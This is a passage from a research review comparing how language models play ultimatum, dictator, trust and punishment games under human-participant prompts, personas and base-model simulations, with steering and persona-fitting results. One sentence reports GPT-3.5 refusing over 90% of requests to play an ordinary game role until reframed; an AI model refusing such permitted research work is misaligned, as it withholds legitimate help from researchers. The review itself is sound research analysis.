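The second request raised offers in every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's offer rose by only half a percentage point. GPT-3.5 and Sonnet offered less, which brought their offers closer to the villagers'.

The villagers' average is unusually low, partly because the original experimenters worded the instructions to draw out low offers. The instructions state that a responder who wants money should accept anything, so "a proposer should offer the minimum possible amount". Nearly half of the proposers played for the smallest stake, where offers were highest, so the human average falls to 17% if each of the four stakes counts equally, as it does for the models.

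With the second request, six of the ten models offered between 35% and 45%, close to the 40% that proposers usually offer in other experiments. So the request may have moved their offers towards the well-known result of the ultimatum game rather than towards what people would offer after reading advice to offer as little as possible. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contains both considerations, even with a single request. Before one offer of 5 rupees out of 20, it wrote that proposers in many experiments offer 30–40%. Before another, it alternated between the 1 rupee favoured by the instructions and the 5, 8 or 10 that a person might offer. Measured against the usual 40%, Opus, GPT-4 and Kimi became much more human-like when the prompt repeated the request.

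After the second request, the spread of Opus's offers and their response to the stake were also less like the villagers'. With one request, Opus's offers had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points after the regression accounted for stake and wealth, compared with 13 for the villagers. Its offers fell by about 4.4 points for every tenfold rise in the stake, compared with 4.6 for the villagers. The stake effects were only roughly alike, since Opus offered 37% of 200 rupees but 8% of 2,000, while the villagers' offers fell steadily. With two requests, Opus's standard deviation dropped to about 3 points and the effect of the stake to about half a point. Sonnet 4.5's offers stopped varying and were exactly 30% in all 1,500 replies.

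With the second request, some models also reacted more strongly to prior earnings, which had no significant effect on the villagers' offers. Kimi offered about 8 points less when the first prompt gave it 493 rupees of prior wealth, and this difference grew to 22 points with the second request. For GPT-4o, the difference grew from 7 to 12 points.

### Personas copied from real participants

In one condition, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, removed the human identity. They used a third-party punishment game, in which one player divides 30 points with another while an observer with 10 points looks on. The observer can pay between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings but gets nothing in return, so a selfish observer would never pay. Each observer saw 60 rounds with different strangers, and the splits ranged from 15–15 to 20–10 in the divider's favour.

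The human observers were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults. For each of them, Liu and colleagues created one agent in each of four models. The agent's persona gave the person's age, gender, home city and scores on five psychological measures, including depression and sensitivity to injustice. It ended by instructing the agent to forget that it was an AI model. The researchers then ran another 1,017 agents per model without the persona.

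Without the persona, the prompt was close to a no-role prompt, but it still described the player as taking part in a game and mentioned a participant fee, which hints at a human. GPT-3.5 refused more than 90% of the requests until the researchers added a system message calling it a fictional human participant. They changed only the persona between conditions, so GPT-3.5 presumably kept a human role in both.

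| Observer | Rounds with punishment, without → with persona | Standard deviation between agents, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% → 86% | 3 → 5 |
| o3-mini | 75% → 68% | 3 → 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% → 82% | 1 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% → 79% | 2 → 11 |
| People | 35% | 21 |

Five of the six splits were unequal, so an observer who punished every unequal split, whatever the cost, and never an equal one would punish in 83% of rounds. Without personas, the two DeepSeek models averaged exactly this rate, and their agents hardly differed. People punished more when the split was more unequal and less when punishment cost more.

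Personas moved three of the four averages slightly towards the human average. The largest change, in o3-mini, closed 7 points of a 40-point gap. Personas affected the spread much more. With them, agents based on o3-mini differed from each other almost as much as people did, and those based on DeepSeek-R1 differed about half as much. Agents based on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 still varied far too little.

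Liu and colleagues conclude that personas make the agents more valid as simulated participants. For their main evidence, they calculated whether agents who gave high answers in one round also gave high answers in another, for every pair of rounds, and compared the resulting pattern with the human one. A perfect match would score 1. For choices and reported emotions combined, adding personas raised the score from about zero to 0.75 for o3-mini, 0.65 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.18 for GPT-3.5.

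Part of this improvement comes from the method. Agents without personas all receive the same prompt, so they have no lasting differences for the method to detect. The score also compares groups rather than individuals, so it would be the same if the researchers had shuffled the personas among the participants. The improvement is evidence that the agents differed in some of the ways people do, but it doesn't show that an agent predicted the participant it was matched with. Some measures got worse with personas. DeepSeek-V3's reported feelings about the splits matched the human pattern better without personas (0.83) than with them (0.50). DeepSeek-R1's reported feelings averaged −32 on a scale from −100 to 100 without personas and −40 with them, while people averaged about −1.

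The persona and the instruction to forget being an AI also always appeared together. A third condition with only the instruction would have shown whether it is enough to change how the model plays, or whether the model also needs a particular human persona. The trait scores are a plausible source of the variation, because the instruction would have been the same for every agent.

### Personas in other games

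Wang and colleagues compared prompts without a persona with prompts such as "I want you to act as a male decision maker". In one task, the model divided 100 points between itself and another player 25 times, and the value of a point changed from round to round. The researchers tested whether a single stable preference could explain all 25 choices. If a player chooses division A when B would have used fewer points, and later chooses B when A would have used fewer points, no stable preference explains both choices. The researchers' index is 1 if a player never contradicts itself in this way, and it falls as the contradictions waste more points.

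Without personas, the four models scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for consistency, compared with averages of 0.86 to 0.97 in similar experiments with people. None of the 14 personas significantly changed any model's consistency, either in this task or in a second one about risk. But personas did significantly change what the models chose in the dictator game and other games. A model can therefore behave like a rational player in two roles but with different preferences in each. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were also more consistent than people when asked to play humans, so the role did not make them more human-like in this respect.

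In the trust game, Ou and colleagues found that telling chatbots to be selfish or unselfish slightly widened the gap between their behavior and people's. Google's Bard hardly changed as a sender. When told to be selfish, it still passed 49% of its points in a single game, about the same as people, while ChatGPT-4 passed 23%. The wider gap is unsurprising because the prompt asked for an extreme character, while the human comparison group was made up of ordinary participants. Cook and colleagues gave models ordinary characters instead, which made little difference to most of them.

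### Do newer assistants act as if they were human?

If an assistant already plays as a human would, a human-participant prompt should change little. Gu argued in June 2026 that this is happening. Gu repeated the Araujo and Uhlig experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. As before, each chatbot played for itself or advised a user, against a person or an AI. Gu collected 6,832 offers, and 8,532 answers from chatbots as responders.

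All five chatbots offered between 30% and 47% on average, which is within the normal human range, and none was as extremely generous or selfish as some models in the earlier study. They offered 4 to 25 percentage points more when the responder was human. As responders, they set a minimum acceptable share that was 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a human, and they accepted a smaller share when the stakes were larger. They also gave up 25% to 63% of the money they could have earned. Gu calls the cause "identity internalization", meaning that repeated training on human feedback has led models to behave as if they were human. Gu's main argument is that the chatbots still respond differently to humans when they have no user to serve, so loyalty to a user can't fully explain the difference.

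The simpler explanation that newer models choose fair splits under every prompt can't be strictly true. In Gu's data, the chatbots offered less than 50% on average, and their offers to people and AIs differed, in one case by 25 points.

However, the same differences fit Gu's explanation badly. A chatbot that behaved as if it were human should demand about as much for itself as it recommends to a human user, but all five demanded considerably less. They seem to have applied one standard to people and another to AIs, which a chatbot can do by knowing about people, without identifying as human. They may also have made larger offers to human responders to reduce the risk of rejection, which matters whether or not the chatbot has a user to serve.

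The difference between the two groups of models does seem real. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, five of the six models set a lower minimum when they advised a human responder than when they answered for themselves, while Llama 3.2 set a higher one. The reductions ranged from less than half a point for GPT-5 mini to 11 points for DeepSeek, in regressions that control for the stake and the type of proposer. All five of Gu's chatbots did the opposite of the majority in that experiment.

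It is harder to attribute the change to time or training. Gu tested consumer products, which have system prompts, and Einwiller and colleagues found that system prompts can affect generosity. Araujo and Uhlig ran all their models on a laptop except GPT-5 mini, which they reached through its API. Generosity also does not follow a model's age. GPT-5 mini was the newest model in the earlier study and made the smallest offers. When it advised a person on how to divide $10 with someone else, it proposed offering only about 3.5%, which people would almost certainly reject.

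Other recent models gave less than half under a different prompt. In Polachek and colleagues' dictator game, Opus gave between 0% and 10% on average, depending on the stake, and GPT-5.1 gave between 13% and 47%. These results show that models don't always split fairly, but they are weak evidence of what these models do by default because the prompts included the advice to give as little as possible.

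The ultimatum game is a poor test of whether a model plays fairly or plays as a human, because the usual human offer of 40% is close to an equal split. The dictator game separates the two better because about a third of people give nothing. A model that behaved as if it were human would also give nothing on many runs, even under an assistant prompt, while a model with a fixed preference for fairness would give half every time. Most of the older assistants in Einwiller and colleagues' study were closer to always giving half.

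### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the prompts that each study compared. Only the first five rows involve a human role or a persona.

| Study and game | Prompts compared | Change in the model's play | Closer to people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polachek and colleagues: ultimatum | Human-participant prompt with the request made once or twice | Offers rose in seven of ten models | On average, four models closer, four further away, two about the same |
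| Liu and colleagues: third-party punishment | Near no-role prompt; human-participant prompt with a persona | Three of four models punished slightly less, and agents differed more | Mostly yes, but still punished about twice as often as people |
| Wang and colleagues: dividing points | No persona; human persona | No change in consistency | No |
| Ou and colleagues: trust | No-role prompt; selfish or unselfish persona | Depended on the chatbot | Slightly further away |
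| Cook and colleagues: dictator | No persona; fictional American | Little change in nine of ten models | No, most stayed near an equal split |
| Einwiller and colleagues: dictator | Assistant prompt; no-role prompt | Little change, except in Mixtral | No, most stayed near an equal split |
| Araujo and Uhlig: ultimatum | Playing for itself; advice prompt | Four of six models offered less when advising | No human role tested |
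| Gu: ultimatum | Playing for itself; advice prompt | All five chatbots set a higher minimum when acting for a human | No human role tested |

None of these studies tests all four prompts (human participant, typical person, assistant and no role) on the same game. Ma compares a human role with a prediction prompt, but neither condition measures what the assistant would choose. Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a human role can make a model behave more like people, but their personas included detailed psychological scores that most human-participant prompts lack.

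Other researchers have varied the identities in these games without giving the model a human role. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a repeated public goods game that identified the players by the names of AI models, and deliberately left out human personas. *Social Priors* (October 2026) changed the other player. It trained models on favourable or hostile descriptions of AI users, then had them play the trust game with $10. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the models with the hostile training sent $7.30 to a person described in general terms but only $3.70 to an AI-assistant user. Since a partner's description alone can halve what a model sends, a comparison of human and assistant roles would have to describe the other player the same way in both prompts.

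## Why might a human role fail to produce human play?

When a model in a human role doesn't play like people, there are three main explanations. Post-training may have narrowed a model that could imitate many writers into one that writes mainly as the assistant. The model may be answering with a norm it has read about, because writers praise equal splits more often than they report selfish ones. Or it may treat a request for a human choice as a request for an admirable or average one. More than one explanation could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

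### From many voices to one

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue for the narrowing explanation. Their argument starts with what a base model learns. Its training text comes from a vast number of people, each with a character, mood and purpose that the text doesn't label. If *c* is the text so far, *u* is what comes next and *z* is the writer's hidden state, then

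*p*(*u* | *c*) = ∫ *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *c*) d*z*.

We can generate a continuation of a text by first drawing a writer who might have produced the text so far, then drawing what that writer would say next. Training a model to predict text pushes its probabilities towards this mixture of different writers' continuations. If the context contains little information about the writer, many writers remain possible and the continuations vary widely. More context rules out some of these writers.

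Post-training rewards a consistent voice and similar replies to the same prompt. According to Kang and colleagues, the model's goals can still depend on the context afterwards, but its personality mostly can't. If so, telling the model that it is a teacher gives it facts to mention, but not the range of personalities found among teachers.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, describe a mechanism that could cause the narrowing. In a standard form of training on human ratings, the ideal result gives each answer *x* the probability

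*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*τ*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability before this training, *r*(*x*) is the raters' score, and a larger *τ* keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose a base model playing dictator with $10 gives nothing 40% of the time, $3 20% of the time and $5 40% of the time, for an average of $2.60. If raters score the $3 gift one point above nothing and the $5 gift two points above nothing, and *τ* is 1, the shares become about 10%, 14% and 76%. The average rises to $4.21. The same change makes the model more generous and less varied, which is how many assistants differ from people.

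The narrowing explanation predicts that a base model will match people better than the assistant made from it, and that a persona will change how an assistant talks more than what it chooses. Kang and colleagues tested the first prediction on conversations, not games. They had the base and post-trained versions of seven open models continue real conversations in place of the human speaker. They told the post-trained versions, "You are simulating a user in the following dialogue".

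The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a measure of how closely their replies overlapped with people's, where 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. Their post-trained versions scored substantially lower, and their replies were more repetitive. But when the researchers compared sequences of conversational moves, such as a request followed by information, the post-trained version of Qwen 2.5 14B did about as well as its base version.

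In one test, the simulated user was planning a day out and had a private list of preferences, including outdoor seating. When the other speaker opened by asking how they were, the real person and the base model both said they were fine, while the post-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Post-trained models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per turn on average, compared with 0.9 for people. They treated the description of a person as a list of things to act out. A model given a persona in an economic game might similarly use every choice to display its character's best-known trait.

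The argument's weakest step is the assumption that the training text is representative of how people act. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that models learn from what people say rather than from direct records of what they do, and that stated intentions often differ from actions. A base model could perfectly imitate how people write about sharing money and still be wrong about how much they share.

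### Base models in the same games

In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had base models play dictator and trust games. They first had a base model write life stories by answering interview questions about childhood, family and work. A post-trained model rejected answers that contained computer code or factual inconsistencies. They then matched the stories to the demographics of real participants in four earlier studies, and added a question and answer that stated the year of the original study.

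The participants were American Democrats and Republicans, who knew only the other player's party. They had $10 or, in one study, 10 raffle tickets. The table compares people with simulations by the base version of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The amounts are simple averages over the four combinations of the players' parties.

| Game and year | Average given or sent: people | Simulated | Extra for own party: people | Simulated |
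|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dictator, 2014 | 3.18 | 3.90 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Dictator, 2019 | 3.83 | 3.62 | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| Trust, 2015 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Trust, 2019 | 3.85 | 4.12 | 1.94 | 1.75 |

These averages are much closer to people's than most results from post-trained models in human roles, but the match depended on the procedure. Without the year and a set of consistency checks, the simulated dictators' extra gift to their own party fell to 0.33 for 2014 and 1.14 for 2019. The checks included reminders of the player's identity and party, and those reminders alone could have widened the gap between parties.

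Moon and colleagues also replaced the life stories with short descriptions, such as a list of demographic answers or a brief biography, and gave these to the same base models. In the 2014 dictator game, human Republicans gave their own party 65 cents more than the other party. The three base models produced gaps of 58 to 73 cents with life stories, but only 11 to 30 cents with short descriptions. In the trust games, the life stories were not always better.

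This experiment compares long descriptions with short ones, though it is sometimes taken as a comparison between base models and chat models. No chat model played the games, so the experiment can't show that post-training is to blame. If anything, the failures with short descriptions suggest another cause, since these models missed the human pattern without any post-training. The main results are also group averages, so they don't show whether the share of simulated people who gave nothing matched the human share.

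Shapira and colleagues compared base models directly with their post-trained versions, but on predicting human play rather than on playing. They used 120 pairs of models and 10,050 human decisions from games with several rounds, including bargaining and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each comparison, the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions won. Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. In bargaining and negotiation, base models were still ahead by 105 to 3 when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do, and by 100 to 6 when it included a selfish persona. Rewording the request did almost nothing to close the gap, as the narrowing explanation predicts.

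In one-shot games with two options per player, however, the post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons. They also won more often in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, before the players had any history. The dictator game and most ultimatum games in this field are also one-shot, so the results from repeated games may not apply to them. But the one-shot results don't show that post-trained models would match how people play the dictator game, because a model can correlate well with people while its choices are far too uniform.

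### How much of the assistant survives

Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. This picture is similar to the persona mixture. A role prompt might then bring out another character, and several studies have looked inside models to see how far this happens.

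Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three open models to play 275 roles. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and found the dimension along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end.

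Models given roles close to the assistant often kept identifying as an AI. When researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they shifted its activations away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A persona with an ordinary profession may therefore replace the assistant identity less fully than its biography suggests.

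Kang and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues' work as evidence that the assistant's lack of variety persists under persona prompts. Lu and colleagues' own conclusion is weaker. They found that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant character, and that emotional or philosophical conversations can pull them away from it. Practical requests with a clear task kept them in the assistant character. A request to divide $10 and reply with a number is closer to a practical request, so it probably does little to bring out another character.

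Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found that the form of the role matters. They had the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model write stories and reply to users as the assistant or as one of four characters, including a janitor and an English teacher. They analysed its activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into many simpler components called features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas.

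Danilov and colleagues identified features that, when strengthened, made a character behave more like an assistant, for example by repeatedly offering help. On average, these features were active in 82% of the assistant's replies and 57% of the role-played replies, but in at most about 2% of the stories. Of the four characters, the teacher had the style closest to the assistant's. A prompt that says "You are a teacher" may therefore preserve more of the assistant's behavior than a story about a teacher does. This could be one reason Aher and colleagues' third-person ultimatum game worked well, though Danilov and colleagues tested no games and used a different model.

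A model can also state a character's identity without fully adopting the character's outlook. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical people such as Darwin. It adopted the character's identity in every test, but its answers to open questions scored an average of only 59 out of 100 for staying in character. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. Prompting the model to play someone who believed a false statement did little to make the classifier label that statement as true. This result is about factual beliefs, though, and a model could adopt a character's selfishness while keeping its modern knowledge.

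### A norm learned from text

If a model answers with a norm it has read about, its choices should depend on how people write about the game. They should be closest to the norm when the game is famous or has an obvious fair answer, and further from it when the researcher disguises the game. Since the norm would come from ordinary text, base models should follow it too.

Some earlier results suggest possible reasons. GPT-4 overestimated how much human dictators give, and disguising the dictator game usually lowered models' offers, although the disguise also changed their role. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave away 46% as dictator but sent only 16% in the trust game, where people send about half. A generally generous model should send more in the trust game, since every dollar sent becomes three for the other player. The difference may arise because the dictator prompt asks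 the model to divide $100, which has an obvious fair answer, while the trust game has none.

The results from base models are less supportive. Mistral Small's simulated dictators gave about 7 percentage points more than people in the 2014 study but 2 points less in the 2019 study, so the model had no consistent bias towards generosity. The 2014 instructions included the sentence "The more money you obtain, the more successful you will be." People gave less in that study than in the later one, while the simulated dictators gave more. This sentence may have had too little effect on the model, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

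Shapira and colleagues say that post-training creates a "normative bias", a term they use for a bias towards both the behaviour that raters approve of and the solutions of game theory. In one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer than the base models' to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The two norms conflict in a dictator game, because raters would presumably approve of an equal split, while game theory predicts that a selfish player will give nothing.

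This makes the explanation hard to refute. A model that gives half could be following a fairness norm, one that gives nothing could be following an economics textbook, and one that alternates could be following both. A proper test would specify beforehand which norm each prompt should bring out. No study found so far has counted how often training text praises equal splits and how often it records selfish ones, so the explanation's premise is still an assumption.

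### An admirable person or an average one

A model asked to choose as a human should give about half if it plays an admirable person, or roughly 30% on nearly every run if it plays an average one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something like playing the average person in the ultimatum game, where it offered exactly 30% every time after the second request to respond as a human. In the dictator game, the choices of many models in human roles cluster at giving nothing and giving half, which neither interpretation explains by itself.

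Moon and colleagues argue that post-training weakens or removes negative human traits, so the populations that post-trained models simulate leave out people who have them. They call this the "Lake Wobegon effect", after the fictional town where all the children are above average. As evidence, they cite earlier research in which personas written by such models rarely mentioned hardship or social difficulties.

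An admirable human and a helpful assistant would often give the same amount, so an equal split can't show which of them the model is playing. In two of the three models Lu and colleagues studied, "generous" was among the five traits, out of 240, most similar to the default assistant. Asking the model to play someone less admirable is a more useful test. The request would fail if post-training had removed the ability to play selfishly, but a single word might be enough to change the model's play if it had only defaulted to an admirable human.

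Adding a single word to the prompt is often enough to make a model less generous. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) reports that GPT models told to be selfish or competitive consistently gave nothing in the dictator game, while those told to be cooperative did give. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the word "selfish" more than halved Llama's average gift, which brought it closer to the human average. So at least in these models, post-training changed the default but did not remove the ability to play less generously. Post-training may still have narrowed the range of people a model portrays by default, because a model can obey an instruction to be selfish and still fail to produce selfish people at a realistic rate when told only to play a human.

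### What one changed word does inside the model

Zhang and colleagues also studied how the word changed Llama's gifts by examining the model's activations. Like Cook and colleagues, they subtracted the activations under one prompt from those under another. Their two prompts differed only in whether they used the word "generous" or "selfish". They then used a sparse autoencoder to identify which features accounted for the difference.

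A feature might respond to a particular wording rather than to generosity, so the researchers repeated the comparison with eight other pairs of prompts that changed the amount of money or used words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that appeared every time and always pointed in the same direction, then selected the 2,048 with the largest contributions. These made up 0.024% of the features in the model's 32 layers, and most were in the middle layers.

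These features could have accompanied the change in giving without causing it. To check, the researchers ran the generous prompt again but replaced the features' values with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Gifts fell, and the reverse swap raised them. The features with the largest effect were more active during multi-step reasoning than during quick judgements about things like sentiment. Swapping 328 of them lowered the average gift under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points. Swapping 327 features associated with quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and swapping a random set of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6 points.

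Zhang and colleagues then returned to the neutral prompt and added the difference between the generous and selfish patterns directly to the model's activations. This moved gifts towards half, and subtracting the difference moved them towards zero. The same adjustment worked in other games. In the trust game, the average amount sent rose from 16% to 43% with the difference added and fell to 3% with it subtracted. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles barely changed, so the adjustment was not just making the model write larger or smaller numbers.

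The meaning of the individual features is less clear. The researchers labelled each feature by the words it made more likely, using a list that counted "0" and "small" as self-interest and "50" and "half" as fairness. When the answer is an amount of money, a feature that promotes "50" may have more to do with writing the answer than with fairness. The prompt pairs with $20, $70 and $128 reduce this problem, because half of each amount is a different number.

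The study shows that a model can move between generous and selfish play without any change in whether the prompt calls it a human or an AI. A different gift under a human-participant prompt is therefore not enough to show that the model has taken on a human identity. The study provides no direct evidence about human and assistant roles, because every dictator prompt called the player a "decision maker". If the model took this to mean a human or an assistant in both prompts, the subtraction would largely have removed that role.

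Researchers could test the roles with the same method by replacing "generous decision maker" and "selfish decision maker" with "AI assistant" and "human participant", then comparing the new difference in activations with the old one. If the two differences point in much the same direction, and swapping the shared features changes the gifts, the human role would be acting largely as an instruction to be less generous. If the gifts change but the differences have little in common, the role would be affecting the model some other way.

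## Can a human role be made to reproduce the spread of human choices?

Asking a model many times to play the same human role usually produces a narrow set of choices. Researchers can widen it by giving different copies of the model different role descriptions. They then adjust the descriptions, or the number of copies that get each one, until the combined answers resemble human data. A close match on those data proves little by itself, because enough adjustment can produce a match to almost any data. A better test is whether the same simulated players also match people in games that the researchers didn't use for the adjustment.

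### Matching an average with two personas

Suppose a researcher has two personas for the dictator game, one that always gives nothing and one that always gives half. If a share *w* of the simulated players gives half, the average gift is

*w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 0% = *w* × 50%.

To match the human average of 28%, *w* has to be 0.56. The table compares this mixture with the simplified human population used earlier, in which everyone who gives some other amount gives 35%.

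| Gift | People | Mixture |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 36% | 44% |
| 35% of the money | 42% | 0% |
| Half | 17% | 56% |
| Everything | 5% | 0% |

The mixture's average matches the human average, and its standard deviation is close, at 25 percentage points compared with 26 for people. But 47% of people give amounts that neither persona ever gives, so at least 47% of the mixture's answers would have to change to match the human distribution. Changing the personas' weights can't reduce this figure, because it only moves players between giving nothing and giving half.

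The researcher could match the human choices perfectly by adding a persona that always gives 35% and one that always gives everything. The personas would then be just a list of the human answers. They would still give the same amounts if the dictator had earned the money, whereas people would give less.

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, write the general problem as a choice of weights. If *P* is the human distribution and *P̂*ₖ is the distribution of the model's answers under prompt *k*, the best mixture minimises

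*d*(*P*, Σ *w*ₖ*P̂*ₖ), with every *w*ₖ ≥ 0 and Σ *w*ₖ = 1,

where *d* is a measure of the distance between two distributions. They also use another method, which keeps one prompt template and adjusts numbers inside it.

### Fitting three players to six dictator games

Manning and Horton used the template method on six dictator games from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In these games, the dictator chooses between two fixed splits, "Left" and "Right", instead of naming an amount. In one game, Left gives the dictator 600 and the other player 400, while Right gives the dictator 300 and the other player 700. People divided fairly evenly between the options in five games. In the sixth, they all avoided an option that made nobody better off.

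GPT-4o played each game 1,000 times with a no-role prompt and strongly favoured Right in nearly every game. Its share of Left answers differed from the human share by an average of 42 percentage points. In the example above, Right is both the more generous option and the second one listed, so the preference could reflect the generosity typical of assistants or a habit of picking the second option, and the example doesn't show which.

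Charness and Rabin had explained dictators' choices by three motives: efficiency (a wish to increase the players' combined payoff), self-interest and dislike of inequality. Manning and Horton's template gives a player a level from 1 to 10 for each motive. The printed template doesn't say whether the player is human. The simulated population had three types of player in equal numbers, each with its own levels for the three motives, so the researchers had nine levels to set.

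They began with random levels, asked each player 30 times, and measured the average gap from the human shares across all six games at once. A search program then used the results so far to pick the next levels to try. The search covered 20 combinations, out of more than 160 million possible ones, and the researchers kept the best:

| Simulated player | Efficiency | Self-interest | Dislike of inequality |
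|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Together, these players reduced the average gap from 42 points to 20. Player C is close to the selfish player of economic theory. Player A has a strong wish for money and an equally strong dislike of inequality, and the prompt doesn't specify which takes priority, so that was left to GPT-4o. The levels are settings that happened to work for GPT-4o, and nobody measured them in a person.

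These games are also an easy test of spread because, like the responder's choice in the ultimatum game, they offer only two options.

### Testing the players on other games

Manning and Horton next put the same three players, with their levels unchanged, into 20 two-stage games from the same 2002 study. Person A either takes a fixed split or lets Person B choose between two other splits. In one game, A can take 750 and leave B with nothing, or let B choose between 400 each and a split of 750 for A and 375 for B. Among people, 47% of those playing A took the 750, and 61% of those playing B chose 400 each.

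The table gives the average gap from the human shares, in percentage points. The last column gives the gap for a guess that people will always divide 50–50, calculated from the human results that Manning and Horton report.

| Role | GPT-4o, no role | Fitted players | 50–50 guess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person A | 52 | 17 | 21 |
| Person B | 29 | 15 | 27 |

The fitted players matched human choices more closely than the no-role prompt did in 31 of the 40 decisions. They also beat the 50–50 guess, by a clear margin for Person B but by only about 4 points for Person A. Much of the improvement for Person A therefore came from no longer giving nearly the same answer every time, which a 50–50 guess would also achieve.

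The researchers repeated the search with three traits unrelated to money to test whether any adjustable description would work as well. The new template included ratings of the player's love of the television comedy *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim. No combination of ratings that the search tried matched human choices in the original six games better than the no-role prompt did. In the two-stage games, the best combination was closer to human choices than the no-role prompt in 32.5% of decisions, further away in 22.5% and equally close in the rest.

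So the fit depended on GPT-4o connecting the described motives to the payoffs. This required little reasoning, because the useful template comes close to stating what to choose. For example, if the prompt gives top priority to the combined payoff, the model only has to add up the numbers.

The last test used eight new three-player games, in which one player picks between two splits for the whole group. Manning and Horton registered their plan and the players' levels before 494 people made their choices for real money. The average gap was 25.9 points for the no-role prompt, 26.4 for the irrelevant traits and 20.6 for the fitted players. The fitted players did at least as well as both alternatives in five of the eight games.

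The improvement of about a fifth is smaller than in the two-stage games, and guessing a 50–50 split for every game might have done better still. People all made the same choice in one game but divided fairly evenly in the other seven. Those seven would have needed splits of about 66 to 34 for the guess to be off by 20.6 points on average.

### A perfect fit that fails

Manning and Horton used the weighting method on a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more shekels. Someone who expects the other player to request 20 should therefore request 19, someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. In the original experiment with 108 students, 62% requested 17 or 18. GPT-4o, given no role in the prompt, requested 19 in 87% of 1,000 games.

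The researchers wrote ten prompts for players who think different numbers of steps ahead, then looked for the weighted mixture that best matched human choices. Nearly half the weight went to a player who varies between one and three steps, and a third to one who varies between none and five. The mismatch with the human distribution fell from 2.7 to 0.3, where 0 is a perfect match. On two variants of the game held back from the fitting, it fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28.

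Ten other players, each instructed always to pick one particular number, perfectly matched the spread of human choices in the original game. But they did worse than the no-role prompt on both variants, because they could not react when the payoffs changed.

This experiment does not isolate the effect of the human role. Every strategic prompt began "You are a human being with all the cognitive biases and heuristics", and the model reasoned in writing before it chose. The no-role prompt had neither the opening sentence nor the written reasoning. A mixture that kept the sentence but left out the levels of reasoning would have shown how much the sentence contributes.

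Finally, the researchers defined a family of 883,320 variants, drew 1,500 at random and recruited people to play them. After exclusions, they had choices from 4,249 people in 1,490 games. On average, the strategic mixture gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as the no-role prompt did, 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium of game theory did, and only 1.22 times as much as an even spread across all the options did. That last result is still a real success, since the researchers had fixed the weights months earlier using a single game. The even spread, however, predicted people better than GPT-4o without a role.

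### Descriptions taken from real people

Researchers can use trait levels measured in real people instead of searching for levels that work. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) created 1,000 players for the ultimatum game from a survey of 1,000 Americans, who had answered with money at stake. Each player got one respondent's scores on up to 21 traits, such as altruism, patience and willingness to punish, along with age, gender, country and a reasoning-test score. The prompt said "Play the following game as someone of this personality." The temperature was zero, so differences between the players had to come almost entirely from the descriptions.

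The table shows the Wasserstein distance, multiplied by 100, between each model's choices and those of people in an earlier set of classroom experiments. The columns with traits show the result for whichever version came closer to people, the one with all 21 traits or the one with six.

| Model | Offers: no persona | Offers: traits | Responses: no persona | Responses: traits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
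| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.25 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

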